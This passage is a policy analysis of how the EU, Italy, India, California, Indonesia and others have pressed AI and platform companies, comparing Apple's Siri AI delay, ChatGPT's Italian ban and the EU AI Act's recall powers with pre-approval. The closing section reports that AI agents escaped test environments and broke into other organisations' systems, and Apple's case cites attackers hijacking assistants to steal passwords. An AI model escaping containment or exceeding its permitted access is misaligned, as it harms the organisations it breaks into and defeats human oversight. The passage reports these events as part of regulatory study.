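Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) interprets the Commission's position as requiring that any rival assistant be able to read and send messages, make purchases, open files and act inside any app, without the user watching. Apple objected that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photographs. It had designed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, to give rivals safer access to the same functions as Siri. Apple offered to launch Siri AI in the EU immediately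 and phase in the intermediary over 18 months. The Commission rejected this and Apple's other proposals.

According to PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*, which draws on Reuters, the Commission described the offer differently, as a request for an 18-month exemption. Both descriptions can be true, since Apple's plan would have given Siri AI a head start of up to 18 months over rivals on the devices where the Act requires equal treatment. Leading models change every few months, so a competition authority could hardly treat that head start as minor. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the decision not to launch was "Apple's and Apple's only", PYMNTS reported.

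Apple did offer Siri AI in the EU on the Mac and the Vision Pro headset, which is unusually good evidence about why it withheld the iPhone version. The GDPR and the AI Act apply to Macs and iPhones alike, so neither law can explain why Apple released the assistant on one but not the other. The Commission has designated the iPhone's and iPad's operating systems under the Digital Markets Act, but not the Mac's. A lack of French can't be the reason either, because Aymeric found that Siri AI already answered in French on European Macs. The iPhone version also worked well enough for Apple to offer it in the United States.

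Chen (2026) reported in *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* that users in China also had to wait for the new Siri. It was therefore unavailable in two of the world's largest markets.

The tone has softened since June, but European iPhones still lacked Siri AI in early November. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, met Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, around the end of June. Reuters' *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook* gives the Commission's positive account of the meeting. Apple released the new iPhone software on 14 September without Siri AI in the EU. In early October, according to Aymeric, Bloomberg expected no EU launch before 2027 and possibly a much longer wait. By the end of October, Apple was also calling the talks constructive. *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), from the German technology site mobiFlip, relays a journalist's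 report from an Apple event that the outlook was better than the company's official wording suggested. The site itself guesses that Siri AI will launch in the EU in spring 2027.

### Legal uncertainty or political pressure

The companies say they could not tell what the law required, or could not meet its requirements safely. Their critics say the companies used European customers to pressure Brussels. The dates help somewhat in choosing between these explanations.

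| Product | United States | EU | Gap | Law blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | Data protection |
| Llama 3.2, multimodal versions | September 2024 | Excluded by licence | None set | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhone | October 2024 | April 2025 | 5 months | Digital Markets Act |
| Live translation with AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | 3 months | Digital Markets Act |
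| Siri AI on iPhone | September 2026 (beta) | Not by early November 2026 | None set | Digital Markets Act |

Three of the five products eventually launched in Europe, although the EU had not repealed the law that the company had blamed. This is consistent with the companies' account that their engineers and lawyers needed time to work out how to comply. It is also consistent with a company applying pressure, finding that the Commission would not change its position, and then launching because it was losing money or goodwill.

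The companies have reason to fear penalties. The maximum fine is 4% of a company's worldwide turnover under the GDPR and 10% under the Digital Markets Act, and in April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million under the latter. GovAI's comparison with Britain also supports the companies. Britain's data protection law has much the same text as the EU's, yet they delayed fewer models there, which suggests they were not just protesting against the text. A critic could answer that the companies aimed their pressure at the EU because its rules matter more to them.

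The critics rely partly on how Apple announced the delay. Nicolas (2026), in *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa* on the German Apple news site ifun.de, found the unusually sharp press release more remarkable than the delay itself and read it as an attempt to control the story early. Aymeric relays Bloomberg's view that Apple was counting on frustrated customers to turn public opinion against the regulator, and adds that this had not yet worked. An article on thevergetoday.pages.dev quotes another critic who calls the move "very much a lobbying tactic".

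mobiFlip argues that Apple was using the EU as a pretext. In its view Siri AI probably wasn't finished, German was missing even from the test version, and Apple could have launched a reduced assistant in the EU, as Google does with Gemini. The missing German is a fair point about Germany. It doesn't explain why Apple withheld the iPhone version from French speakers, who already had Siri AI on their Macs. The suggestion of a reduced version is harder for Apple to answer. An assistant that could not control other apps would have given rivals much less to claim, although Apple might reply that such an assistant would hardly be worth launching.

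It is also unclear how hard Apple tried to comply. *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, a commentary on the dispute, cites a report that Apple had no engineers working on opening Siri AI to competitors. If that is right, the 18-month plan was an offer to start work once the Commission had agreed, and Apple was not close to a solution when it blamed the regulator. But a company may reasonably hesitate to build an interface that a regulator has already said it won't accept.

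In the article on thevergetoday.pages.dev, Michael Veale, a professor of technology law at University College London, compares Apple's approach to security to a Jenga tower, because it depends on Apple controlling every layer and might collapse if outsiders could connect to it. On this view, Apple's security worry is genuine but results from how Apple chose to build its products. Apple has already relaxed its own rules so that Siri AI can do more.

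The Mac comparison shows which law mattered, but it can't settle the argument about motive. The iPhone is where the Act creates a duty to help rivals, and it is also the product with which Apple could annoy the most Europeans. Under either explanation, Apple would withhold the iPhone version and release the Mac one. How the dispute ends may provide better evidence. mobiFlip attributes the improved mood to a settlement over alternative app stores, a separate argument under the same Act. Apple will have the better case if Siri AI arrives together with a working intermediary, and the critics will if it arrives after a concession on some other subject, with no change in how rivals connect to the iPhone.

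A company can have both motives. Its lawyers may advise waiting, and its lobbyists may then use the delay as leverage. The mix of motives matters less to a government deciding whether to require a safety case than it does in a debate about Apple's honesty, because either way the company withheld the product and officials had to decide whether to accept going without it.

### From data and competition law to safety approval

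Neither the GDPR nor the Digital Markets Act required Meta or Apple to get approval before launching. Both companies could have released their products and argued about compliance afterwards, at the risk of a fine. Requiring pre-approval would remove that choice. It would also remove some of the uncertainty that the companies complained about, because a developer with an approved safety case would know that it could sell its model. GovAI's evidence that delays fell as regulators clarified the rules suggests that developers would value a clear answer, if it came quickly.

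Withholding the products in these disputes also cost the companies little, so the profit at stake in the bargaining model was small. Meta charged nothing for Llama, so it gave up little revenue by excluding European companies. Apple went on selling iPhones in the EU without Siri AI. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money from the models themselves, which probably makes them less willing to stay out of the EU than Meta and Apple were. Consistent with this, Meta had the highest rate of delay in GovAI's data. Withholding can become more expensive for Apple as well. By November, according to mobiFlip, it was keeping HomeView, a new home device, out of the EU along with the assistant, and so giving up hardware sales.

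The demands also differed in kind. The Digital Markets Act would require Apple to help its competitors for as long as it sells the iPhone in Europe. A safety case costs money and may reveal secrets to officials, but it doesn't give rivals access to the developer's product. Apple could also claim to be protecting its users' security from a reckless regulator. A developer that refused to show an authority why its model was safe would find it harder to make that argument. However, a company can usually redesign a feature to satisfy a competition authority, whereas nobody may know how to make a very capable model safe enough to be approved.

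Google's Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, came closest to having a launch that depended on satisfying a regulator. Google released Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and planned to bring it to the EU in June. Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced that Google had not yet given it a detailed briefing or an assessment of the risks to personal data, and that the launch would not go ahead that week. Google postponed the launch, talked to the regulator, and gave users more information and more control over their data. It launched Bard in the EU in July and agreed to report back to the regulator after three months.

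The Irish regulator had no power to license chatbots, and its concern was privacy. Google, a leading developer, still held Bard back from the EU, a large importing market, for about a month while it supplied documents and made changes. People elsewhere kept using Bard during the talks. Meta and Apple likewise released their products on time in the United States. The EU influenced what its own residents could use and when, but no company in these cases delayed a launch in the rest of the world.

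## Threats and bans that were tested

Google, Meta and Apple held back products that Europeans had never been able to use. The stakes are higher when a government blocks an entire service that people already rely on, because the developer loses its profit from older models as well as new ones and the government has to deal with annoyed users.

### ChatGPT in Italy

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced that it had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* traces the order to a data breach affecting ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages.

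OpenAI itself took ChatGPT offline in Italy in response, according to The Express Tribune's *ChatGPT can resume in Italy if meets data watchdog's demands* (2023). Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the regulator's second order, records a meeting with OpenAI's managers on 5 April. It also records letters over the next two days in which the company offered to cooperate and asked the Garante to revoke the ban. The Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met a list of conditions by 30 April. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after four weeks offline.

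Italy's conditions were easy to meet. OpenAI had to publish clearer information, let people object to the use of their data for training, and ask users their age, but it did not have to retrain anything. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reports that OpenAI made some of the new information available outside Europe too, so the Italian order had a slight effect abroad.

Italy has about 59 million people and accounts for only a small part of OpenAI's market, but the company risked losing more than that market because the same data protection law applies throughout the EU. In mid-April, the other national regulators set up a joint task force on ChatGPT. Unlike in the bargaining model, other states seemed more likely to act if the company refused than if it complied.

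Italians lost a product with few substitutes, since Google had not yet launched Bard in the EU. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called the ban disproportionate. But the Garante is independent of the government, so its members did not have to worry about voters who wanted ChatGPT back. They kept their inquiry open after the service returned, and in December 2024 they announced a €15 million fine, which OpenAI said it would appeal.

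OpenAI's return worked rather like pre-approval. The company described its changes to an authority, waited for an answer and then resumed the service. But the authority was judging privacy notices, which are much easier to assess than the safety of a frontier model.

### Altman's threat to leave the EU

Less than four weeks after ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested the company might leave the EU. The European Parliament was then working on its draft of the AI Act. According to a Reuters story carried by Rappler, the draft would have made companies disclose any copyrighted material they had used to develop systems like ChatGPT. Altman also worried that the law would class OpenAI's models as "high-risk", which would bring heavier duties.

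*OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) reported on 24 May that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the rules. Altman said the company would try to comply first. According to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*, he also told Reuters he had heard that lawmakers would soften the draft. He may therefore have made the remark partly to encourage them to do so.

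Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible for the bill, said its rules were not negotiable. Kim van Sparrentak, a member of parliament who had worked on it, said lawmakers would not let American companies blackmail them. Altman wrote two days after his first remark that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The Decoder's *AI overregulation* (2023) said it was obvious that the company had never meant to hand such a large market to Google.

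Altman gave up very little by withdrawing the threat, because the Act was still a draft and OpenAI had no new duties yet. The final law is milder on both points. Developers must publish a summary of their training material, and a general-purpose model is not automatically high-risk. Crediting the threat with these changes would be a mistake, because OpenAI had been lobbying on the high-risk question since 2022, and France and Germany later pressed for lighter rules for their own reasons.

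### India's permission requirement

India came closer than any other importing state to requiring pre-approval. In February 2024, with a general election due that spring, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini answered that critics had described some of his policies that way. TechCrunch's *India reverses AI stance, requires government approval for model launches* reports that Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the deputy IT minister, accused Google of violating India's internet rules and criminal code.

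On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent platforms an advisory, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000*. Under it, anyone offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to users on the "Indian Internet" would need the government's explicit permission and would have to label the output as possibly wrong. Platforms also had to prevent bias and threats to election integrity, and to label synthetic media that could mislead people. The ministry told platforms to comply immediately and report on their compliance within 15 days, and it warned of prosecution under existing law.

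Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024) lists eight recipients: Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google, Twitter, Snap, Microsoft and ShareChat. All but ShareChat were American. OpenAI was not on the list, and the ministry tried to reach it through Microsoft, its investor and sales partner.

On paper this was pre-approval, but it did not require developers to submit a safety case. Hasgeek's *AI ecosystem feedback on MeitY’s Advisory*, a summary of objections from Indian developers, points out that the ministry had not said which office would grant permission, how to apply, or what tests a model had to pass. The ministry also had not defined "under-testing" or "unreliable", so Google could have argued that Gemini was thoroughly tested and did not need permission.

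A developer deciding whether to apply could not have known what an application would cost, how long a decision would take or how likely refusal was. An approval rule that vague is likely to drive away some developers that would have accepted a stricter but clearer one.

The legal basis was also weak. The advisory cited India's Information Technology Act and its rules, but *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (Sinha, 2024) found no provision in the Act that let the government require prior approval. Advisories in India explain existing law and have no legal force themselves. The ministry admitted that this one was not binding, although Chandrasekhar said it was "signalling that this is the future of regulation".

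Three days later Chandrasekhar tried to calm the industry with two posts on X. He said the advisory applied only to "significant platforms" and not to startups, a distinction the text did not make. Rediff's *AI Advisory* also quotes him calling permission an "insurance policy" for platforms that consumers could otherwise sue. Sinha wondered what law allowed the government to offer such insurance, and why startups should have to go without it. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) raised a more basic doubt about whether the rules behind the advisory applied to AI models, since they covered online intermediaries and publishers and did not explicitly include AI models in either group.

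The loudest critics were entrepreneurs and investors. The founder of Kisan AI, a startup building tools for Indian farmers, called the advisory demotivating after four years of work. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the American AI company Perplexity, called it a bad move by India. Others called it a new "license raj", after the system of permits that restricted Indian business for decades after independence. Some founders expected the rule to help the largest American companies, which could afford the testing and the lawyers. Nachiappan (2024) says in *India's Nimble AI Approach* that foreign technology firms also objected sharply.

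On 15 March, just before the first reports were due, the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the requirements to get permission and file reports. The new version still called for platforms to label unreliable models and synthetic media but, like the first, it was not binding. Business Today thought the remaining duties were much the same in softer language, while *India's foray into regulating AI*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found that the new version widened the consequences of disobeying.

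The ministry dropped the rule although no frontier developer had publicly threatened to leave. Slashdot's *India Drops Plan To Require Approval For AI Model Launches*, which quotes TechCrunch, attributes the retreat to criticism from local and foreign entrepreneurs and investors. The government was also divided. *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024), a study based partly on 17 anonymous interviews, cites an official who suggested that the permission rule came from another agency's influence, not from the ministry itself. The ministry generally preferred light regulation. This is one official's account, and a ministry has reason to disown an unpopular rule, but it helps explain why the ministry dropped the rule in two weeks.

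The Indian case is therefore weak evidence of whether Google or OpenAI would have applied for permission. Both had reasons to stay in a country with well over a billion people, even if few of them yet paid for AI. The Internet Governance Project thought the Indian market was too large for technology giants to ignore. India, for its part, stood to lose foreign models that its startups were building on. A binding law, with a competent office and a deadline for its decisions, would have been a much better test.

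India has since become more interested in regulation, but also more worried about losing access to models. In December 2025 the Press Information Bureau denied that the government was leaving risky systems unchecked, in *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025). By the following summer the more immediate problem was that the United States might restrict exports of its best models. *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026), an ANI news report, quotes S. Krishnan, the top official at the IT ministry, as saying that India could not have "abrupt cut-offs". In July he cited the American restrictions as evidence that opinion had moved towards regulation, according to Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026).

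It isn't clear that India wants to try pre-approval again. In September ministry sources said that India was not at the frontier and had no reason to pause its own research, though it was tightening the rules for reporting AI incidents, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). On 8 October The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) reported that the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had promised a consultation paper on AI safety rules within a month. The paper had still not appeared on 6 December, when Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry blamed the delay on recent developments in advanced models.

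### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

Indonesia and Malaysia acted after the harm had happened, and with more success. In early January 2026, people were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexually explicit images of women and children without consent and sharing them on X, the social network in the same group. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed the next day, according to *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026). They were the first countries to block it, according to *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026). The Philippines soon blocked it too.

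Malaysia blocked Grok for about two weeks and Indonesia for about three. RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026), published on 1 February, quotes an Indonesian official as saying that his ministry was restoring access "conditionally" after X sent a written commitment with concrete steps to prevent misuse. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) dates Indonesia's decision about a week earlier. The ministry kept the right to suspend Grok again. Malaysia accepted similar promises.

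These governments risked little because their residents could use ChatGPT or Gemini instead, and few politicians wanted to defend the images. The demand was also easy for xAI to meet, because it could filter requests without changing the underlying model. The News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* reports that the company told the Philippines it would adapt Grok to the local market and exclude all pornography there.

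How much the blocks contributed is harder to judge, because regulators in Europe and elsewhere were condemning Grok at the same time. In mid-January X announced limits on editing pictures of real people, and some of those limits would probably have come without the blocks. Indonesia and Malaysia also accepted a promise, which is much weaker than evidence that the filters worked.

### SB 1047 and the threat to leave California

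California is in a different position because it hosts several of the leading developers. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to adapt from an existing model. Developers would have had to write safety protocols, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down the models they controlled. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of a catastrophe such as mass deaths. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that they would also have had to send their safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could sue over harm. SB 1047 did not require state approval before release, but it was far stricter than anything California has passed since.

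Opponents warned that the bill would drive the industry out of California. OpenAI wrote in August 2024 that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave the state for better opportunities. After the veto, the state's chamber of commerce said the bill would have put California's place as the global hub of innovation "at tremendous risk" (CalChamber, 2024).

But moving its head office out of California would not have freed a company from the bill, which applied to developers "doing business in California" (thevergetoday.pages.dev, *California ai safety bill 1047 vetoed gavin newsom*). Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, made this point in reply to OpenAI. To escape the bill, a developer would also have had to give up its customers in the state, which has about 39 million people and produces roughly a seventh of American economic output.

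The opponents had a reasonable argument about growth. Founders might start their next company in another state, and investors might follow them, even if the law still covered their sales in California. The state would then lose jobs and taxes without any existing developer carrying out a threat. Because this loss would be slow and hard to measure, opponents could easily exaggerate it, but a governor would also find it hard to dismiss.

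Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be equally dangerous, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to large models even for basic tasks, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He did not mention relocation, but he began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Concern for the industry's future in the state therefore probably played some part in the veto, though the message is worded too diplomatically to show how much.

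A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires safety frameworks and incident reports but no shutdown capability or audits. It also protects employees who raise concerns. Anthropic supported it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI still have their headquarters in San Francisco. But SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047 would have, so their staying is weak evidence of how they would have reacted to the earlier bill.

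### News in Canada and X in Brazil

Meta has carried out a threat of this kind in Canada. The Online News Act, passed in June 2023, required large platforms to pay publishers for news. Officials estimated that this would cost Meta about C$62 million a year and Google about C$172 million. In August, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram for everyone in Canada, as it had said it would. The government stopped buying advertisements on both services, and ministers condemned Meta that month because thousands of people forced from their homes by wildfires could not share news reports on them. The law and Meta's block both remained in place.

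C$62 million is a small sum for Meta, but Meta thought news was worth even less. It said news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds, and early data from outside trackers showed Canadians using Facebook about as much as before. Publishers lost most of the attention they had received from both platforms. Meta could also remove news without withdrawing anything else, much as it had excluded Europeans from some Llama models while keeping its social networks available there.

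Google also threatened to remove news in response to the same Canadian law, but doing so would have made its search engine noticeably worse. In November 2023 it agreed to pay C$100 million a year, well below the official estimate. The value of news to each company's product is a better explanation for why Google settled and Meta didn't than Canada's market or the government's determination, which were the same in both disputes.

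In Brazil, X resisted and then gave in completely. Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge, ordered it to block accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. X refused and closed its Brazilian office in August 2024, which left it without the local legal representative that Brazilian law requires. On 30 August Moraes suspended X across Brazil and set a fine of 50,000 reais a day, about $9,000, for anyone who evaded the suspension. A panel of his colleagues upheld his decision to suspend X.

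X had more than 20 million users in Brazil, and many of them moved to rivals such as Bluesky and Threads within days. The court also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet company of X's owner, Elon Musk, and took money from them towards X's fines. X then blocked the user accounts in dispute, paid the rest of its fines and appointed a representative, and Moraes let it return on 8 October. The fines totalled about $5 million, so money alone can't explain why X held out for more than five weeks. Musk had presented the dispute as a matter of free speech, and he lost some credibility by backing down. The dispute also came before the United States put heavier pressure on other countries over their technology rules in 2025 and 2026. That pressure might have encouraged X to hold out for longer.

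### What the outcomes followed

| Dispute | Demand | What the company risked by refusing | Duration | Who gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Privacy information, a way to object, an age check | Italy, and perhaps other EU countries | 4 weeks | OpenAI |
| OpenAI and the EU, 2023 | Disclosure and risk duties in a draft law | The EU market | 2 days | OpenAI dropped its threat |
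| India, 2024 | Permission for under-tested models | A huge market with little revenue so far | 2 weeks | The government |
| Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia, 2026 | An end to sexualised images of real people | Two markets, and more blocks elsewhere | 2 to 3 weeks | xAI, by promising changes |
| SB 1047 in California, 2024 | Safety protocols, audits, a shutdown capability | Customers in California | Never took effect | The state |
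| Meta in Canada | Payment for news | News posts, but no other part of its service | Since August 2023 | Neither |
| Google in Canada, 2023 | Payment for news | News in its search results | 5 months | Both, through a cheaper deal |
| X in Brazil, 2024 | Blocked accounts, fines, a representative | Over 20 million users, and Starlink's money | Over 5 weeks | X |

Market size explains little about these outcomes. Malaysia, with about 35 million people, got promises from xAI, while India withdrew its rule and Canada failed to move Meta. Comparing the cost of complying with what the company would lose by refusing explains more. OpenAI and xAI could comply cheaply and keep a whole service running. Meta faced a modest bill but could avoid it by giving up something it hardly valued. X fits this explanation poorly, because it fought for weeks over a demand that would have cost it little money.

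The availability of substitutes mattered less than one might expect. The Garante held to its demands even though Italians had few alternatives to ChatGPT. In Brazil, the several alternatives to X may have mainly put pressure on the company, which could see its users moving to other platforms.

Political resolve probably mattered a good deal, but calling a government resolute because it won is circular. Who made the decision is a safer thing to compare. Italy's independent regulator and a Brazilian court used clear legal powers, and neither had to face voters. In India and California, elected politicians gave up rules that an important industry disliked, and India's ministry had no clear power to impose its rule anyway. But the elected governments of Canada, Indonesia and Malaysia held out, so the difference between elected and unelected decision-makers is a tendency at most.

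Eight disputes can't support much more than that, especially as they are not a random sample. They are well known because somebody made a public threat or blocked a popular service. If a company's private threat persuades a ministry to drop a rule before it is published, outsiders don't hear of it, so these cases probably make threats look weaker than they are. The disputes are also not independent, since OpenAI appears in two and Musk's companies in another two.

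The larger problem with applying these cases to pre-approval is that most of the demands were easy to meet. They concerned privacy, offensive content or payments, and a company could comply in a few weeks without delaying its next product. The cases make it likely that an importing state with real legal powers can get minor changes to a service its residents already use, even if its market is small. A demand for a safety case that delayed every new model by months would be much harder to meet. India came closest to making such a demand, but withdrew it before any developer had to choose between applying for approval and leaving the country.

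## What the European Union can and cannot block under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a binding law enforced by the AI Office, part of the European Commission, whereas India's permission rule had no clear legal basis and no office to run it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to order a general-purpose model off the EU market and fine its developer, but it has no general power to make developers wait for approval before release. It also has much less power over models that a developer is still testing, keeps for its own staff or offers only outside the EU.

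### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk", which by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce the serious risks it poses, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Open-weight models above the threshold are not exempt. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, which matters little for frontier developers because they replace their models so often.

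Enforcement normally starts with the Commission using Article 91 of the Act to demand a developer's technical documents and anything else it needs to check compliance. If that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by sending the office a formal alert.

For these evaluations, the Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let it ask for the source code, the trained parameters, the servers that host the model and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't watch what the evaluators try. The Commission may appoint outside experts, but it has to consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in the previous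 12 months. This precaution is sensible, but it may rule out some of the few people who know how to test a frontier model.

*Article 93* gives the Commission its strongest powers. The Commission can tell a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. It can also tell the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. These are all formally "requests", but a developer that ignores one risks a fine under *Article 101* of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $6 billion, roughly a third of the yearly profit estimated earlier for its European business, so one such fine would cost it less than leaving Europe.

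Before fining a developer, the Commission must find that it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The Commission must also send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Both sides may often be better off settling. If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

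### How recall differs from pre-approval

Unlike pre-approval, the AI Act lets a developer sell its model while the Commission assembles a case against it.

| | Approval of a safety case | Recall under Article 93 | Urgent interim order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to make the case | The developer | The Commission | The Commission |
| What they have to show | The model is safe enough | The recall is necessary and appropriate | An apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage |
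| When | Before release | After release | Before or after release |
| If the authority does nothing | The model stays off the market | The model stays on the market | The developer can sell the model |

Article 93 expressly requires an evaluation before an order to reduce a systemic risk, but not before a recall. A court would probably still expect good evidence for a recall, since it is the more drastic step. Gathering that evidence takes time, and the model may be obsolete by the end. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out that a developer can also say it has shut the model down and now uses a different one.

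The interim order is the closest the Commission can come to blocking a model before release. Article 5(3) of the procedural rules allows the Commission to act urgently on an apparent infringement, including by "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission should usually know that a model is coming, because a developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10²⁵ threshold, which can happen well before training ends. If the developer seemed to have skipped its risk assessment and the danger was serious, the Commission could order it to hold the model back.

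But the Commission would have to justify each order separately. It could not use Article 5(3) to hold back every new model until somebody had read a safety case, because most launches would involve neither an apparent infringement nor an emergency. A developer could also challenge an order's legal basis in court. The procedural rules rest on two provisions of the Act that let the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines. The developer could argue that a power to keep products off the market goes beyond such arrangements, and that only the EU's legislators could have created it.

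A company has to persuade the Commission only when it claims that a model that passes the threshold poses no systemic risk. It doesn't have to keep the model off the market while the Commission decides. If the Commission rejects the claim, the only consequence is that the company remains subject to the stricter duties.

A true pre-approval rule would therefore require amending the Act. The EU's legislators could pass such a rule, as they have for medicines, but American objections to the existing law suggest that they would face strong opposition.

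### The report that developers send to the AI Office

The Act describes the duties for systemic-risk models in general terms. The EU's code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns those duties into specific commitments. A developer that signs the code can use it to show compliance. One that doesn't sign has to explain why its own methods are adequate, and the Commission assesses the explanation.

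Signatories of the code's safety chapter must give the AI Office a "Safety and Security Model Report" on each systemic-risk model by the time they launch it in the EU. A company acting in good faith can send an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 working days later. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal analysis from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quotes some of the required contents. The developer must describe how people have used the model and are likely to use it, including any use in building or supervising other models, and outline the techniques it plans to use to develop the model further over the next six months.

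The developer's justification for going ahead is the part closest to a safety case. The developer must explain in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable and what safety margins it has allowed, so a list of test scores would not be enough. It must also identify foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case includes a similar condition. The developer also promises to proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

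However, the developer chooses the criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether its own model meets them. Unlike Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the code sets no common numerical limit. The developer can also launch the model without the AI Office's agreement, and before anyone there has read the report. If the report arrives on launch day, Europeans will already be using the model when officials read it.

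If a report is poor, the AI Office could still ask for the missing evidence under Article 91, test a doubtful claim under Article 92 and demand changes under Article 93. A developer that expects this has a reason to write a careful report, and a company that already writes one would find a formal safety case less expensive to prepare. An approval rule would mainly add a wait before release and the chance of refusal.

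### Who signed the code

About two dozen companies had signed the whole code by August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began. They included the three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere.

xAI signed only the safety chapter. It objected to the rest of the code, and particularly to the copyright rules, as harmful to innovation. For the purposes of pre-approval this is an informative choice, because xAI accepted the chapter that contains the model report and rejected the parts that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

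Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the list of signatories either. Meta and the Chinese companies still have to obey the Act if they offer their models in the EU, but the AI Office may find it hard to collect a fine from a Chinese company that gives away an open-weight model and has no business in Europe.

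The signatures are good evidence that leading developers will write a fairly demanding safety document in order to sell in the EU, but weak evidence that they would wait for an official to approve it. The companies accepted paperwork but faced no delay and no chance of refusal. The Commission also made signing attractive by promising that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, and would work with them so that their models could reach the EU market without delay.

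Meta's refusal to sign the voluntary code is no better as evidence of what it would do under an approval rule, because Meta lost no customers by refusing. It did lose customers by excluding Europeans from some Llama models.

### Whether the Act covers models in testing

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' computer systems. The Commission's response was the first serious test of how far its new powers extend.

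By late September the European Commission had sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 developers, according to Soares. On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss models escaping human control. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told the panel that one of the three topics covered by the first requests was security, including whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

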